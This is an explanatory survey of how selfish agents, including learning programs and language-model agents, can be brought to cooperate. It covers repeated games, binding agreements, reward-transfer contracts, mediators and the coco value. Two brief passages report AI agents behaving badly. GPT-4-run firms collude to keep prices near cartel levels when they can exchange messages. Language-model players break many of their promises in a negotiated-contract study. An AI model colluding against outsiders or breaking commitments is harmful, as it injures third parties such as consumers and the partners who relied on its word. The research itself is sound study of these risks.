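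*Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (2025) tries to use recommendations to steer learning programs out of this trap. The programs are Q-learners, which estimate from experience how good each route is in each state, and the recommender chooses which state each one sees. The recommender could reliably steer even large groups towards the best outcome without controlling their choices. However, that outcome is not an equilibrium. When the drivers are split evenly between the ordinary routes, any driver who switched to the link would finish in 1 instead of 1.5, so an agent that worked this out would stop following the recommendation.

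Language-model agents may find potential games easier than many other games because potential games always have an equilibrium that does not require randomising. According to *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (2025), agents that rely on prompts alone have trouble reaching stable outcomes, especially when an equilibrium requires randomising. *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (2025) tests language-model agents on repeated versions of the Braess network, partly because the known equilibrium gives a benchmark for their choices.

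### What repetition can enforce

In the prisoner's dilemma, two selfish players can escape mutual defection if they expect to meet again. Suppose both follow a policy that game theorists call grim trigger, which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever. A player who keeps cooperating gets 3 in every round. One who defects gets 5 once and 1 in every later round. With a discount factor of γ, cooperation is at least as good if

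$$\frac{3}{1-\gamma} \;\ge\; 5 + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}, \quad \text{that is,} \quad 3 \ge 5(1-\gamma) + \gamma, \quad \text{or} \quad \gamma \ge \tfrac12.$$

At a discount factor of γ = 0.4, cooperating is worth 5 and defecting about 5.67. At γ = 0.6, cooperating is worth 7.5 and defecting 6.5. Garrido-Merchán notes that an experimenter who finds defection at 0.4 and cooperation at 0.6 has measured the threshold at which cooperating becomes worth more than defecting, and has learned little about the learning algorithm.

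Milder punishments require more patient players. Tit-for-tat, for example, sustains cooperation only if γ is at least 2/3, because a less patient player does better by alternating between defecting and cooperating.

The discount factor can also represent the probability of another round. If the players know which round is the last, they have no reason to cooperate in it. Defecting in the second-to-last round therefore carries no penalty, and the same reasoning rules out cooperation in every earlier round.

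Repetition makes the team's outcome possible, along with many others. If both players always defect, neither can gain by cooperating alone, however patient they are. The threat that protects cooperation can also protect an unfair arrangement. Suppose player 2 always cooperates while player 1 defects in every other round, and any departure from this pattern leads to permanent mutual defection. Player 1 averages 4 per round and player 2 averages 1.5. Player 2 dislikes this, but resisting would leave it with 1 per round. With γ = 0.9, neither player gains by breaking the pattern at any point, so this is an equilibrium.

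This is one case of the folk theorem, which explains why repeated games have many equilibria. Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin proved it for discounted rewards in 1986. If the players are patient enough, an even more lopsided equilibrium gives player 1 about 4.3 and player 2 barely more than 1. So a planner who assumes that repetition will make two agents act as a team also assumes that they will settle on the right equilibrium.

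Repetition also sustains cooperation only if the agents can remember and see what happened. Agents whose policies ignore the past can sustain only mutual defection, but one bit of memory is enough for cooperation. If agents see each other's actions only through noise, they must sometimes punish a partner who did nothing wrong, or the threat of punishment will no longer deter defection.

When agents learn to act as a team, they may harm outsiders. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* describes an experiment in which competing firms run by GPT-4 set prices. Without communicating, the firms kept prices above the competitive level but below what a monopolist would charge. When they could exchange messages, they reached nearly cartel prices, and did so sooner.

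### Agreements that bind

Non-binding messages are of limited use to agents whose interests conflict. Rosenschein and Genesereth, who rejected the assumption that agents are benevolent, let them make binding deals instead. Each agent submits an offer group, a set of joint actions it is willing to accept, along with an action to take if there is no deal. The deal is a joint action that appears in every offer group, chosen by a fair arbiter if there are several, and every agent must carry out its part.

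In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent can safely offer its favourite outcome, in which it alone defects, but should not offer the one in which it alone cooperates. Rosenschein and Genesereth also proved that rational agents need not offer an outcome if another is better for everyone, so neither needs to offer mutual defection. Each agent can work out that the other will refuse to cooperate alone, so it loses nothing by also offering mutual cooperation. This is then the only outcome both agents offer, and they must carry it out.

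The arbiter also helps agents who already agree. Two rescuers who face a heavy penalty for splitting up can both offer "both left" and "both right", and the arbiter chooses a door for them.

Hard bargaining can still prevent a deal. In the game of chicken, each agent gets 3 from a compromise, 5 if only the other gives way and 2 if it alone gives way. An agent that expects the other to accept anything worth at least 2 should offer only the outcome worth 5 to itself. If both agents reason this way, their offers do not overlap and they reach no deal. Rosenschein and Genesereth suggested letting agents offer a package that the other side must accept or reject as a whole, such as a fair draw between two outcomes.

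An agreement about actions is also hard to enforce when one side cannot see what the other does. Kraus (1996), in *An overview of incentive contracting*, studied agents that hire contractors whose effort they cannot observe. Promising a favour in return is unreliable, because the contractor may never need one. Kraus proposes payments that depend on what the hiring agent can observe. Suppose a contractor succeeds with probability 0.9 if it makes an effort that costs it 3, and with probability 0.4 if it makes none. A fixed fee gives it no reason to try. With a bonus of *b* for success, trying is at least as good for the contractor as not trying if 0.9*b* − 3 ≥ 0.4*b*, so the bonus must be at least 6.

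### Contracts between learning agents

In a long task, an agreement that specifies everyone's actions has to cover every situation that might arise. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) points out that this can be burdensome, and favours agreements that only transfer rewards and leave the agents free to choose their own actions.

Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, describe contracts of this kind. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, suppose the players agree that anyone who defects pays the other 2.5. If both defect, the payments cancel out. The payoffs become:

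| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 3, 3 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| Player 1 defects | 2.5, 2.5 | 1, 1 |

Under the contract, cooperating is better for each player whatever the other does. The two players' payoffs are equal in every cell, so the contract has turned the dilemma into a team model. Both players want to sign, because without the contract they would defect and get 1 each.

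Christoffersen and colleagues study games in which every agent sees the state, one agent proposes a contract, and any other agent can veto it. They prove that if the available contracts are varied enough, every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the highest possible total reward. (In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, the agents' policies remain best responses from every state, which rules out empty threats.) The result relies on agents accepting any contract that would benefit them, even though an agent that expects someone else to veto the contract loses nothing by vetoing it too.

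The agent that proposes a contract can keep the whole gain from it. In the prisoner's dilemma, the proposer could demand a transfer of 2 in exchange for signing and end up with 5, while the other player gets 1, the same as without a contract. Letting several agents make proposals does not solve this, because the total payoff may then fall short of the maximum. A contract also requires a way to identify who departed from the plan.

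Christoffersen and colleagues tested contracts with groups of two, four and eight learning agents. In the game Cleanup, agents earn rewards by eating apples, which grow only if someone removes waste from a river. Cleaning earns no reward, so selfish learners leave the river dirty. Under a contract, the other agents give some of their own reward to an agent for each piece of waste it removes. Ordinary learning methods worked well in small groups but poorly in larger ones, because the agents had to judge contracts before they had learned to act under them. A two-stage method worked better, in which the agents first practised under randomly drawn contracts and then learned which contracts to propose and accept.

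In Cleanup and two other complex tasks, agents trained with contracts earned more in total than selfish agents or agents who could give each other voluntary gifts, and at least as much as a single controller trained to act for everyone. The exception was an apple-harvesting task with two agents, who had so much space that they hardly got in each other's way. Agents with contracts sometimes earned more than the single controller because the controller had to learn about every combination of the agents' actions. But the researchers designed the form of each contract by hand, the agents chose only a price, and the simulation collected every payment automatically.

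Language-model agents can write the terms of their own agreements. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), pairs of identical models play a board game in which each player must pay coloured chips to cross squares of the same colour. One player starts with red chips and the other with blue, so they often need each other's chips. They can promise to pay for each other's later moves, but they can also break these promises. Across six models, players failed to keep 32% of their promises, ranging from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for the smaller of two Qwen models. In some of these cases, the player didn't have the chips to pay.

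Players could also negotiate a contract before the game. In one version, a program carried out the agreed transfers, and a player who could not make one scored zero. This raised the total reward from 77% to 89% of the maximum. In another version, the negotiation itself served as the contract, and a language model decided at each move whether it applied. On boards where neither player could finish alone, both reached the goal in 61% of games without a contract, 79% with the contract carried out by a program, and 46% with the contract in ordinary language. The two kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, usually too few to finish. Players with a contract in ordinary language more often seemed to believe it was enough, and arranged fewer of the extra exchanges they needed.

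On boards where one player could finish alone, the coded contract raised the weaker player's reward by 68%, while the stronger player had no significant gain. A self-interested stronger player should have asked for something in return. Wyse and colleagues suggest that the models failed to spot profitable terms and settled for balanced ones, so the higher total reward partly reflects poor bargaining.

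### Comparing the routes

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways to sustain cooperation among six language models, mostly from 2025. The models were told to maximise their own points in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma, in which selfish choices hurt the group. When games were repeated, each round had an 80% chance of leading to another. In the reputation setting, players changed partners every round and saw records of their partners' past behaviour. A mediator was a published rule that acted for everyone who delegated to it, for example by cooperating only if all players had delegated. Contracts transferred points. The models proposed and voted on both the mediators and the contracts.

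In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the results after a simulation in which the more successful models gradually replaced the others.

| | Equal mix of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| Single game, nothing added | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.32 | not tested |
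| Reputation, with records of earlier partners | 0.23 | not tested |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

All of these methods can in theory support full cooperation between selfish players, so the differences between them come from what the models managed to work out. Contracts and mediators need only one good proposal, which everyone can then adopt. Reputation requires each player to judge a stranger's record, and the models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record.

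Selection made cooperation more common under repetition, mediation and contracts, and less common in the single game. This is good evidence that the models' cooperation was not just generosity, since selection would have removed generosity that lost points. But the simulation could select only among these six models, none of which had been built to exploit the rules. Tewolde and colleagues also note that bad equilibria remain. For example, everyone can still defect and reject every contract.

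### Splitting a game into a shared part and an opposed part

Selfish agents with an enforceable contract still have to decide who pays whom. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, answer this by splitting any two-player game into a team game and a zero-sum game. If $A$ and $B$ are the two players' payoff tables, then

$$(A, B) = \Big(\frac{A+B}{2}, \frac{A+B}{2}\Big) + \Big(\frac{A-B}{2}, \frac{B-A}{2}\Big).$$

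In the first part the players have equal payoffs, and in the second their payoffs are opposite. The cooperative-competitive value, or coco value, gives each player the highest payoff in the shared part, plus that player's minimax value in the opposed part. For the prisoner's dilemma, the split looks like this:

| Player 1, player 2 | Payoffs | Shared part, each player | Opposed part, player 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
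| Cooperate, cooperate | 3, 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0, 5 | 2.5 | −2.5 |
| Defect, cooperate | 5, 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Defect, defect | 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the shared part, the best outcome is 3, when both players cooperate. In the opposed part, both do best by defecting, which gives 0. Each player's value is therefore 3 + 0 = 3, and neither has to pay the other. The contract with a payment of 2.5 produced the same payoffs as the shared part, because its payments cancel the opposed part.

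A game between two hot-dog sellers leads to a payment. The airport has 80 customers and the beach has 200. Player 1 earns $3 per customer and player 2 earns $1, and they split the customers if they choose the same place:

| | Player 2 at the airport | Player 2 at the beach |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 at the airport | 120, 40 | 240, 200 |
| Player 1 at the beach | 600, 80 | 300, 100 |

Left to themselves, both players go to the beach and earn $400 in total. The best joint choice is for player 1 to go to the beach and player 2 to the airport, which earns $680 in total, or $340 each in the shared part. The opposed part has a minimax value of $100 in player 1's favour. Player 1 should therefore end up with $440 and player 2 with $240, which requires player 1 to pay player 2 $160.

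The sellers can use a team model to choose where to go and a zero-sum model to divide the money. They only calculate the zero-sum game and do not play it, so competing over the division does not reduce the total. Both calculations take polynomial time, while a Nash equilibrium of a general two-player game can be hard to find.

This works only under strong conditions. Someone must enforce both the actions and the payment, or player 1 could keep the $600. The players must be able to transfer payoffs one for one, so a dollar must be worth the same to both. They must also care only about average payoffs, not risk.

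A player may also prefer no agreement. Suppose only player 2 has a choice. It can leave player 1 with 10 and get nothing itself, or lose 1 to destroy player 1's 10. Without an agreement, a selfish player 2 would do no damage, so player 1 would keep 10. The coco value gives player 1 only 5.5 and player 2 the other 4.5, because it takes the threat into account even though player 2 would lose by carrying it out. Player 1 has reason to accept this division only if player 2 can commit to the threat or an arbiter imposes the division.

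Private information makes enforcement harder. *Engineering Cooperation in Two-Player Strategic Games* (Kalai and Kalai, 2010) gives another version of the hot-dog game, in which only one seller knows the weather forecast. Acting separately, the sellers earn about $98 a day on average. With shared information and the best locations they could earn $182, but the informed seller would have to reveal the forecast and then take the worse location, leaving it with $7. Under the coco value it gets $55. Sharing the total equally gives the informed seller a reason to report the forecast honestly, and a separate payment then corrects for the difference in the sellers' positions. For this to work, the sellers must be able to check afterwards what each earned and, in some games, what they would have earned by acting differently.

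The method does not extend easily to larger groups, because a zero-sum game with three or more players has no single minimax value. In *Cooperative strategic games*, Kohlberg and Neyman define a value for any number of players that equals the coco value when there are two. This value reflects the players' ability to threaten one another and to choose whom they share information with.
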